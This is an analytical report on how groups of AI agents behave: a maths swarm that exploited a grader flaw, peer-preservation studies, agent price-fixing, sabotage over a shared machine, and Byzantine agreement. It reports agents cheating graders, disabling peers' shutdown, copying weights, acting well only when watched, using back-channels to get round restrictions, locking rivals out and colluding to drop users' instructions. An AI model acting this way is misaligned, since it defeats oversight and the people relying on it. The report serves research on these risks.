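The whistleblowers' motives are uncertain. Complaining took little effort and could have benefited them, since reopening the problems would have given honest agents a second chance at the credit. These incentives do not explain why some agents stopped work or left. Prover-phi wrote that the problems "were intentionally injected to test for exploitation and alignment", so it may have behaved well partly because it thought it was being tested. The Next Web calls Prover-phi's guess correct, but also reports that the researchers had not set out to test for cheating.

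### Ostrom's principles and the case for open channels

A stricter grader would have stopped this cheat. Paglieri and colleagues do not think such repairs are enough, because agents that search for flaws are fast and persistent, and can look for another flaw once one is fixed. They draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her research on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. She found that the arrangements that lasted tended to share certain features, including graduated sanctions and collective choice. Graduated sanctions are light for a first or minor breach and heavier for repeated or serious ones. Collective choice lets the people bound by the rules take part in changing them. Paglieri and colleagues treat the library as a shared resource and propose both features for swarms of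 agents, together with a way to resolve disputes.

The comparison works fairly well for the resources themselves. The agents shared a pool of problems, which they could use up as fishermen can use up a stock of fish. They also shared a library, which false proofs could pollute, though reading would not use it up. The cheats did both kinds of damage. Ostrom's communities relied on monitoring, and the whistleblowers did some of this among the agents without being asked.

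It works less well for the members of the group. Farmers who share an irrigation canal expect to deal with one another for years, so they have a reason to take a mild warning seriously. The agents' contest lasted 85 minutes, so any scale of penalties would have had to rise from mild to severe within minutes.

Collective choice is also difficult because agents work for a principal, whereas Ostrom's farmers managed the water for their own benefit. Agents that write their own rules may choose ones that the principal would reject, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had working rules about ownership and vetoes. Self-government therefore seems safe only within limits that people set and can enforce.

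The researchers' other main proposal is for developers to give agents attractive communication channels and monitor those channels. Taking legitimate channels away from agents "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels", they write in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* There is some evidence for this beyond the Hugging Face case. Clark describes about 18,000 posts found on an obscure German wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to read the web without writing to it, but in mid-June 2026 they used the wiki to pool answers and share ways round their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

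The Next Web infers from the DeepMind run that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit. The point about the audit is convincing, because prover-beta discovered the fraud by reading the library. The point about prevention is only partly right. Prover-theta would have found the flaw without help, but many of the other agents that cheated learned of it from the library or a peer. A run with no library would show how many agents would have cheated on their own. A compromise would be to delay each proof's entry into the library, which would preserve the record for auditors while slowing the spread of a bad method.

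An open channel may also go unwatched. The feedback channel in this experiment was legitimate, easy to read and full of accurate warnings, but nobody looked at it until the run was over.

### What one swarm can show

The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was probably not a fluke. It does not give the number of runs or the size of the four groups in each, so the figure of 24 whistleblowers in a hundred is not a reliable estimate of how often agents report misconduct in general. Another model might also produce more whistleblowers, or none.

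The task also matters, because fraud is unusually easy to establish in mathematics. Any agent that doubted a proof in the library could open the file and test it. An agent that suspected a colleague of inflating a sales forecast would have much less evidence, and might be slower to complain or more likely to accuse the wrong colleague.

The agents had no power to punish, so the experiment doesn't show whether sanctions would have stopped the cheating or whether the agents would have used them fairly. *Institutional AI* examines the first question in a simulated market. On the second, a game described in AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* gives some reason for concern. Agents running on different companies' models tried to identify saboteurs and voted out suspects. GPT-5 had been quiet because of technical problems, which made the others suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to have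 found a hidden pattern in the blank spaces of a script that GPT-5 had written. The pattern was meaningless, but every other agent voted against GPT-5, which was innocent.

Something similar happened in a simulation by Emergence, a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents accepted false information from other agents without verifying it and voted to "kill" one of their peers. This is the company's account of its own research, so it deserves less weight than a study that outsiders have checked. But both cases point to the same weakness, since the agents voted on an accusation without testing it.

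Prover-rho tested the cheat before complaining about it. A swarm's rules could require such testing, so that an agent lost credit only after others had reproduced the evidence against it and it had been able to respond. False accusations would also need a penalty, because an agent competing for credit can gain as much from getting a rival's valid proof thrown out as from exposing an invalid one.

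### Models that protected other models

Peer auditing also depends on agents being willing to report one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by Potter, Song and colleagues at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, found many cases in which models were not. The researchers gave a model routine work at a fictional company. In some scenarios it had to grade the work of another model, its "peer", which had done so badly that an honest grade would get the peer shut down. In others it had to manage files on a server that was about to close and held the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody asked the model to protect its peer. It only learned from a file or a stored memory how well the two had worked together.

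All eight models the team tested protected their peers in some trials. They inflated grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied the weights to another server, or behaved correctly only when they thought people were watching. They did so more often for peers that had cooperated with them, but also for some that had not. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer, compared with 1% without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected more openly, refusing tasks that would shut a peer down, calling them unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

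The researchers do not claim that these results show solidarity among machines. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), Potter told critics that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and does not imply a motive. The models may be imitating how people protect one another in the models' training text. They may also have recognised the scenarios as tests. Song told Kahn that her team did not know the cause.

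A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, makes loyalty to other AI systems look less likely as an explanation. It repeated the main experiments with five of the models and found the same general pattern, including more protection for friendlier peers. It then kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the peer with a human employee, who would lose their job after a low grade. In the four models tested this way, the rate of misbehaviour did not differ significantly between human and AI colleagues. The models seem reluctant to see any colleague removed, human or AI, which would still be a problem for anyone relying on them for honest grades.

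The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. The replication's figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran the model with the same setup. The results may have changed because Google altered the model or the service around it, but nobody outside the company can check.

Song's team also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind all hundred of DeepMind's mathematics agents, in software that companies use to run agents. It frequently copied a peer's weights to save the peer from deletion. In DeepMind's experiment, the same model reported peers for cheating. The mathematics agents were competing with the agents they reported, which may explain the difference. The consequences for a reported peer were also much milder, since it stood to lose credit rather than be deleted.

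If agents are responding to the severity of the consequences, harsh sanctions could make them less willing to report one another, which would be a practical argument for Ostrom's light first penalties. Researchers could test this by rerunning the mathematics contest with a working complaints channel. They could tell some groups that cheats would lose credit and others that cheats would be deleted, then compare the number of reports.

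## Anthropic's experiments on conformity, price-fixing and sabotage

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026, examines how habits that look harmless in one agent add up when many agents share a codebase, a queue or a market. DeepMind's mathematics agents went wrong after one of them found a flaw in the grader. Most of Anthropic's experiments had no such flaw, and the agents did ordinary jobs such as writing software, selling goods or passing on information.

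Anthropic tested only Claude models, which it develops itself. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an independent critique, points out that Anthropic released the results as a blog post, without a formal paper or code. Most of the findings are unflattering to Claude, which makes them easier to believe. The comparisons between older and newer models deserve more caution, because many of them favour the newer ones. Other researchers have run very similar pricing experiments, so that result can be compared with outside evidence.

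### Agents that share a project

Two of the experiments measured how well agents cooperate when they share a goal. In one, 45 agents looked for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. The group, running on the model Mythos Preview, found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents that worked independently found 21.

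The gap is smaller than it looks, because the group generated 27 million tokens and the independent agents only 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings also came from parts of the code that the researchers had not assigned to the independent agents. Within the parts that both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. The group may therefore have gained more from choosing where to look than from talking. A fairer test would let the independent agents search anywhere too. Even with more tokens, the group missed nine of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, so using both methods may be worthwhile.

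The other experiment required agents to build on one another's work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to make a text-based fantasy game. Agents changed the shared code by opening "pull requests", proposed changes that take effect once somebody merges them. In groups of 80, agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while sharing code.

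All the games were bad. Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it, but this made little difference. According to the critique, this was because the title came with no powers. The chief executive could not cancel work, control a budget or refer an unclear instruction to a person.

### When every agent has the same idea

Copies of one model differ only in their context and the software around them, so they tend to make the same choices even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writers' workshop, given no subject, repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a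 ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

A clash of branch names is easy to fix, but the same habit did more damage when agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and could not communicate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

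A simplified example shows how sensible choices can produce this result. Suppose ten agents share a system that can handle 100 requests a second, and each free place goes to a random request. If every agent asks once a second, the load is well within the system's limit and each agent gets a tenth of the places. If one agent starts asking 30 times a second, it sends 30 of the 39 requests and gets 77% of the places, and the load is still within the limit. But if all ten do this, they send 300 requests a second, three times the limit. Each agent again gets a tenth of the places, and the overload reduces the number of places available. No agent can improve matters alone, because one that went back to asking once a second would get less than half a percent of the places.

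People who share a resource can also ruin it this way, as can a mixture of different models. The collapse is more sudden with identical agents, because they are likely to discover the tactic at about the same time and no patient minority keeps the load down. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. The agents could communicate, and they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once. Conformity makes the members of a group likely to switch together, but it doesn't determine whether they will cooperate.

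Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, though it accepts that this depends on their instructions and how readily the model collaborates. A fixed quota for each agent seems more dependable for the queue, because it works whether or not the agents agree. The critique recommends quotas and compulsory waiting times for this reason.

These are striking examples rather than measured rates, and the queue figures come from a single run. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. But a company that runs many copies of one model on one codebase would have little of that variety. Anderson argues that the monitor for a group of agents should always be a different model, ideally from a different family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor. Shared errors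 also weaken protocols that rely on most members being sound, as the next section explains.

### Why competition should push prices down to cost

Anthropic tested price-fixing with a Bertrand game, a standard model of competition. Several sellers offer the same product and set their prices at the same time. Everyone buys from the cheapest seller, and sellers who tie for the lowest price split the buyers.

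The five kettle sellers faced a similar choice, because a shop that undercut the others took all the buyers until they matched its price. In a single round the others can't respond, so sellers are tempted to undercut each other until the price is a penny above cost, where a further cut would leave no profit. Competition should therefore bring the price down almost to cost, even with only two sellers.

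Repeating the game changes this, because rivals can punish a price cut later. Let M be the total profit per round at the high price, n the number of sellers, and d the value to a seller of a unit of profit next round relative to one now. A seller that keeps to the high price earns M/n every round, which is worth M/(n(1 − d)) in total. If the others respond to undercutting by charging cost for ever, a seller that undercuts takes almost all of M once and then nothing. Keeping to the high price is therefore worthwhile when d is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.875 for eight, so a larger cartel needs more patient members.

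The theory shows that high prices can last, but it doesn't establish that any particular sellers will reach them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, had pairs of conventional learning programs play a Bertrand game for ten million rounds. Prices ended close to cost in 25 of the 28 pairings, which makes it more notable when language models keep prices high.

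### Price-fixing with and without a private channel

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, gave them all the same wholesale price, and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

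Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion but does not give the price at which they matched. The price matters because sellers who had competed down to cost would also charge identical prices.

Other researchers' studies provide the missing figures. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents compete with no contact except through their prices. The instructions asked for long-term profit and did not mention cooperation or price wars. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and an August 2026 revision of the paper found the same with the newer GPT-5.2. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Agents told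 that a lower price could increase sales charged less than agents whose instructions merely repeated the goal of long-term profit, but still more than the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents held back from cutting prices. They paused the game, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars, and let the game continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that concern about price wars contributes to the high prices, and that the written reasoning affects the agent's decisions rather than only justifying them afterwards.

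Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the main contrary evidence in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They ran ten games of up to 1,000 rounds for each of several combinations of sellers, with no messages between them, and compared the final prices with the competitive level. The products in their market differ slightly, so a seller that charges more than its rivals keeps some customers.

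| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar agents | 22% |
| Three similar agents | 36% |
| Four similar agents | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |
| Two agents, one of which can't see its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two agents, one of which seeks only immediate profit | 10% |
| An agent and a simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of one model | 21% |

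Most differences between sellers weakened the collusion. A difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

The figure for five sellers is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report of collusion in groups of up to eight. The private channel may explain part of the difference, since sellers who can talk don't have to discover a shared price by trial and error. Keppo and colleagues also used a fairly small open model, and stronger ones may coordinate in larger groups. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four agents that could see one another's prices settled at the highest price the game allowed. Anthropic does not break down its results by the number of sellers, so its larger groups may have colluded only when they could talk.

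Tuning agents' prompts may also make collusion more stable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents with ordinary prompts colluded only loosely. After the researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to raise profits, the agents held steadier prices, even in new markets. A shop that tuned its agent for profit this way could unintentionally make it better at colluding.

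### What remains after the messages stop

When Anthropic's experiment closed the private channel, the written agreement disappeared but the prices still matched. For a competition authority, this could be worse than leaving the channel open and reading it, because the messages were the clearest evidence of a cartel. Closing such channels still makes sense if larger groups struggle to collude without them, as the results of Keppo and colleagues suggest. But a ban on private channels must be combined with some check on the prices themselves. Reid and colleagues also note that agents could signal through the size or timing of their bids, which a ban on messages would not prevent.

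Another option is to change what each agent can see. Bichler and colleagues started with agents that saw the full history of every seller's prices, then altered one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. In a winner-takes-all market, customers kept 15% of the available gains from trade when both agents set prices every round from full histories. Their share rose to 95% when both agents worked from summaries of their own results, could not see the rival's price and revised their plans only every 25 or 50 rounds.

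Hiding prices does not reliably keep them down, however. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's price noticed from its own sales that customers still bought at high prices, and raised its price after its rival did. The average market price was about a quarter lower than when both agents could see prices, but still far above cost. An online marketplace also has to show prices to customers, so it would be difficult to hide them from a competitor's agent browsing the site as a customer.

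Developers may be able to reduce collusion by changing how they train models. Anderson reports that Claude formed illegal cartels, lied and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Leaving it out has a drawback, though, because resistance to hostile agents is useful in a real market.

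The Bertrand game is also simpler than most markets, because sellers rarely offer identical goods or lose every customer to a rival who charges a penny less. This report later describes a simulated market in which firms choose quantities instead of prices, used to test whether penalties deter collusion.

### When to believe the odd one out

Two further experiments tested whether agents trust one another when they should. In one, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted "scouts" whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The agent could still identify the liar, because a false report would eventually contradict the honest ones. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time,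 while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

The other experiment used a "hidden profile", a design from social psychology. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents held further facts that should have been enough to show that the other was better. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

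Tossing a coin would have produced the right choice half the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the groups because a two-two tie counted as a failure, but discussion among the weaker models clearly did not bring out what the members collectively knew.

Making every agent more sceptical would not fix both problems. If a developer trained agents to discount any report that disagrees with the majority, they would do better in the scout test, where the dissenter is usually the liar, but worse in the hidden-profile test, where the dissenter has the decisive fact. Training them to give more weight to a lone dissenter would have the opposite effects. In both tests, the listener hears one agent disagree with several others, and it can't use a general attitude of trust or suspicion to tell a liar from a well-informed minority.

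A source's past accuracy can help agents decide whether to trust it. The scout test lasts for ten or more decisions, so the listener can learn which source keeps contradicting the others. In the hidden-profile test, the group decides once and has no record to consult, so its members have to examine the new fact itself. Anthropic points out that human institutions also distinguish between sources. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. AI agents, however, usually meet with no reputation to lose and nobody to appeal to.

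Mythos 5 had the best results in both tests, so a better model can evidently improve on both. Scepticism also can't fully explain the hidden-profile failures, because an agent may never mention its private fact, or may mention it once and then give way. The share of correct votes doesn't distinguish these cases from those in which the other agents heard the fact and ignored it, even though the remedies differ.

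### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In its experiment on conflict, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, one in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. The program ran on a machine they all shared, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time. It says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the design, but gives no details.

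Every model Anthropic tested soon concluded that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage them. Agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the shared machine and released self-replicating malware. Some recognised that this was extreme. A Mythos Preview agent described locking the others out as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against the risk of an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

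Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

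That figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because Anthropic counted some runs as truces even though one agent had first won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. In a real system, a lockout could do damage before the agent reversed it. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and may use force sooner.

The figure also doesn't show how often agents fight in practice, since the researchers gave them incompatible instructions and full control of the shared machine. Security specialists interviewed in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* thought the conflict was foreseeable under such conditions. Several recommended giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Most of the specialists work for companies that sell security products or services, but their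 advice is standard and would have prevented the lockouts.

### Truces at the users' expense

In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes on the shared code, removed their malicious software, explained how their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly," and said its peers had shown more integrity.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to a contest that the fastest version of the program would win. The Rust agent expected its language to do well, and reasoned that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping" (choosing the measure to suit itself). After Rust won, the other two agents conceded and abandoned their users' instructions.

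The program could not be written in all three languages, so at least two users had to be disappointed, but nobody consulted them. The user who wanted Go may have had colleagues who could maintain only Go, and may have cared little about speed. The speed contest did not account for such reasons, and one of the competitors had proposed its rules. The truces were polite and ended the sabotage, but they count as collusion if the term includes coordination against the instructions of the agents' principals.

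A count of truces therefore includes both cases where the agents stopped and called a person, leaving the decision to their principals, and cases where they held a contest and acted on the result, making the decision themselves. Anthropic does not say how many of the Mythos 5 truces were of each kind, so the 98% doesn't measure how well the model looked after its users.

Anderson thinks it is important to know how readily agents will abandon their own task for one that a group assigns. Training against this is difficult, he says, because an agent that holds firmly to its instructions is less likely to give in to a swarm but more likely to fight over a shared machine and perhaps to resist correction by people. The agents that obeyed a self-appointed coordinator before the attack on Hugging Face did not hold to their instructions firmly enough, while the older Claude models in the language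 conflict held to theirs too firmly.

*The Agents Called a Truce* proposes controls outside the agents: limits on resources, restricted permissions, rules that halt the work when instructions conflict, and a check on the finished job that the agents cannot waive. It also notes that a coordinator with real authority could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language before work began. Restricted permissions would have limited the sabotage but probably not prevented the contest, since the losing agents needed no special permissions to give up. To keep them from giving up, the system would have to stop an agent from closing or changing its task until the person who assigned it had agreed.

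## Byzantine agreement among language-model agents

Anthropic's experiments showed how hard it is for an agent to tell a liar from a well-informed minority. Computer scientists have studied a narrower version of this problem since 1978, when a NASA project was running several computers side by side so that the system could survive if some failed. They asked how many faulty members such a group can have and still be sure to reach one decision. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease explained the answer in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), which introduced the allegory of the treacherous general.

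Some aircraft, such as the Boeing 777, rely on protocols of this kind. But the theory assumes that non-faulty members follow the protocol exactly and the number of faulty members stays below a known limit. Groups of language-model agents may not meet either condition.

### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, B and C, who must either both attack or both retreat. If the commander is loyal, the loyal lieutenants must also carry out his order. Everyone knows that one of the three may be a traitor, so each lieutenant tells the other what the commander said.

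B hears "attack" from the commander, but C claims to have heard "retreat". C may be a traitor lying about a loyal commander's order, in which case B must attack. Or the commander may be a traitor who sent two different orders, and C is telling the truth. B receives the same messages either way, so he has to attack in both cases. But if the commander is the traitor, C has heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from B, and the same reasoning obliges him to retreat, so the two loyal generals act differently. Further messages don't help, because a traitor can keep his lies consistent.

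Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received from the commander, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has the true order twice, once from the commander and once from the other loyal lieutenant. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on their orders truthfully, so they all have the same three versions and reach the same decision.

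In general, tolerating f faulty participants takes at least 3f + 1 participants in total. Nine generals, for example, can't tolerate three traitors. If they could, three generals could each play three of the nine parts, and a single traitor among the three would control only three parts. The method for nine would then let three generals tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

### Quorums, and what signatures change

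Many practical protocols put a proposal to a vote and adopt it once enough members approve. A group of ten with up to three faulty members can't require more than seven votes, because the three faulty members may never vote.

Seven votes are also enough to prevent two conflicting decisions. Any two groups of seven drawn from ten members share at least four members (7 + 7 − 10 = 4). At most three of those four are faulty, so at least one is honest, and an honest member never votes for two conflicting proposals. The argument fails with nine members, because the group could then require at most six votes, and two groups of six might share only three members, all of whom could be faulty and vote for both proposals.

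Engineers use "safety" to mean that the group never reaches a wrong agreement and "liveness" to mean that it eventually agrees. In the group of ten, the overlap between quorums provides safety, and the seven honest members make liveness possible because they can reach the threshold by themselves. Either property is easy to get without the other. For example, a group that never decides anything is safe but lacks liveness. Raising the threshold to nine votes would make a wrong decision less likely, but two silent members could then block every decision.

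In the problem of the three generals, signatures prevent C from forging an order from the commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can detect this by comparing them and fall back on an agreed default, such as retreat. If messages always arrive within a known time, loyal generals who use signatures can agree however many traitors there are. If messages may be late by an unknown amount, the limit of 3f + 1 applies even with signatures, because nobody can distinguish a silent traitor from a loyal general with a slow messenger.

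Counting signed votes also assumes that each participant has only one key, which a later section on attestation takes up.

### Why language models failed to agree on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, ETH Zurich, 2026) tested whether language models could reach agreement by talking. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent announces a number with a short justification, sees a summary of what the others announced, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

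The agents succeed if, when the game stops, every honest agent holds the same number and at least one honest agent started with it. They have no reason to prefer any particular number. If all the agents were honest, an ordinary program could solve the game in one round by having each agent adopt the lowest number announced.

The researchers used two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of four, eight and sixteen. They first ran 600 games with no faulty agents.

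| Games without faulty agents | Ended in valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that faulty agents may exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that every agent is honest | 75.4% |
| Groups of four, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of sixteen, both models | 33.3% |

Berdoz and colleagues then put eight honest Qwen3-14B agents in a group with one, two, three or four Byzantine agents, which had secret instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. They ran each combination 25 times and report that a single Byzantine agent was enough to make the success rate collapse. The drop is clear, but the exact rates are uncertain with so few games. A measured rate of 50%, for example, would be compatible with anything from about 32% to 68%.

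The games rarely ended in a wrong agreement. Most failures were stalls, in which time ran out while the agents were still talking. This is partly because the rules require a large majority to stop the game, so disagreement causes delay. Byzantine agents could also slow the game by refusing to vote, but that can't explain the harm done by a single Byzantine agent. Adding one to a game with eight honest agents leaves the number of votes needed to stop at six, so the game can still end without the votes of two honest agents. Every honest agent's vote is needed only when three or four Byzantine agents refuse to vote.

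The lone saboteur must therefore have worked mainly by confusing the others, either about which number to choose or about whether they had already chosen one. An honest agent doesn't know which of its peers are honest, so if seven announce 20 and one announces 35, it has to decide whether the dissenter is a saboteur to ignore or an honest agent to persuade. The instructions made this harder than necessary, because one line required all agents to propose the same number to win, while another required only the honest ones to do so. An agent that took the first line literally would never vote to stop while a saboteur disagreed.

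Groups with no saboteur failed for related reasons. The warning alone lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate by 16 percentage points in these groups. The agents also had no rule for breaking ties. They were instructed to look for the number that most agents were proposing, but at the start there usually isn't one. If one agent holds 12 and another holds 30, each may switch to the other's number, and they still disagree. A larger group starts with more numbers to reconcile.

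The models are small by current standards, and the improvement from the smaller to the larger suggests that a frontier model would do much better. However, the saboteurs were weaker than the traitors in the allegory and had fewer options than a real attacker would. They had to send the same message to everybody, couldn't forge or block messages, and used only one strategy.

The experiment also indicates that ordinary software should count votes, break ties and decide when to stop, though models may still be needed to propose an answer or judge its quality.

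### A design that scores every answer

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) proposes DecentLLMs, a system that divides the work roughly in this way. In earlier designs, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. Each faulty leader wastes a round. Voters may also accept a mediocre proposal because it is no worse than their own. For example, if the leader of a group of seven has the fourth-best answer, the leader and the three agents with worse answers form a majority and can approve it, even though three better answers exist.

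DecentLLMs has no leader. It has "worker" agents that answer questions and "evaluator" agents that score the answers, and it proceeds in three steps:

1. The user sends a question to every worker. The workers answer separately, without consulting one another, and send signed answers to the evaluators. A broadcast protocol ensures that all honest evaluators receive the same version of each answer, even if a faulty worker tries to send several.
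2. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20. They cover contradicted facts, invented facts, failure to follow the instructions, departure from the context, and faulty logic.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores through the same kind of broadcast. Each then combines the scores for every answer by taking their geometric median, and the answer with the highest result wins.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' sets of scores. With a single score per evaluator, it is the ordinary median. Suppose three honest evaluators give an answer 80, 85 and 90 out of 100, and two faulty ones give it 0. The average drops to 51, but the median is 80, a score an honest evaluator gave. Because the agents sign their messages and the system assumes a known limit on delays, the system needs only a majority of each group to be honest, instead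 of more than two thirds.

Jo tested the design on 100 difficult multiple-choice questions. It answered 71 correctly, compared with 64 for a system that needs a two-thirds vote and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. However, he did not run the two rival systems, but assumed that the leader would propose the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass the vote, which is the worst case for a system with a leader. The comparison also leaves out the option of having the stronger evaluators answer the questions themselves. This might have worked as well, since the workers were fairly small open models and the evaluators included much stronger ones, such as OpenAI's o3.

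Speed is the more convincing advantage. The consensus stage took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were faulty, whereas the simulated leader systems slowed with each additional faulty leader. The slowdown again assumes the worst case, in which all the faulty leaders come first.

In another test, Jo combined eight honest evaluators with a growing number of faulty ones, which gave full marks to a faulty worker and zero to every other worker. The system chose a correct answer with up to six faulty evaluators. With seven, it chose the faulty worker's answer, even though the honest evaluators still outnumbered the faulty ones eight to seven. A likely reason is that the faulty evaluators gave identical scores, while the honest ones disagreed about how good each answer was. Jo notes that such disagreement makes the geometric median easier to manipulate. The attack was also crude, because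 the faulty worker inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. A worker that made one plausible error would have been harder to mark down.

### When many agents fail together

In the theory of Byzantine faults, a member is honest if it follows the protocol, even if its answer is wrong. If all ten members of a group misread a contract in the same way, they will agree on the wrong reading, just as the kettle sellers could agree on a false wholesale price.

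The guarantee also holds only if the number of faulty members stays within a limit, and designers usually have to guess whether it will. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the group will exceed its limit of three about 1.3% of the time. If the agents all fail together, because they run on the same model or read the same misleading document, that figure rises to 10%.

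Adding agents helps only if their faults are independent. A group of 31 agents can tolerate ten faults. If each agent has a 10% risk of being faulty, independent faults would exceed that limit about once in eight thousand cases, but agents that all fail together would still exceed it in one case out of ten. Partial dependence is nearly as bad. If half of each agent's risk came from a flaw shared by every agent, the smaller group of ten would exceed its limit about 5% of the time, almost entirely because of that flaw.

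Anthropic's experiments found that agents running on the same model tend to make the same choices. Anderson warns that misalignment caused by something the agents read or experience during a task might also be correlated across copies.

The number of faulty members may also grow while the protocol is running. Redwood Research argues that a misaligned agent may be able to recruit others just by asking for help, or even by letting them see what it is doing. A group that starts with two faulty members out of ten might have five by the time it votes.

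DecentLLMs has some protection against this because its workers can't read one another's answers. Jo suggests that rounds of debate could improve the answers and bring the evaluators' scores closer together. But debate would also give a persuasive faulty agent a chance to win over honest ones, and evaluators who agree because one of them convinced the rest no longer provide independent checks. Recording their scores before any discussion, for later comparison, would preserve some of the benefits of both debate and independent scoring.

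### One agent against twenty-four

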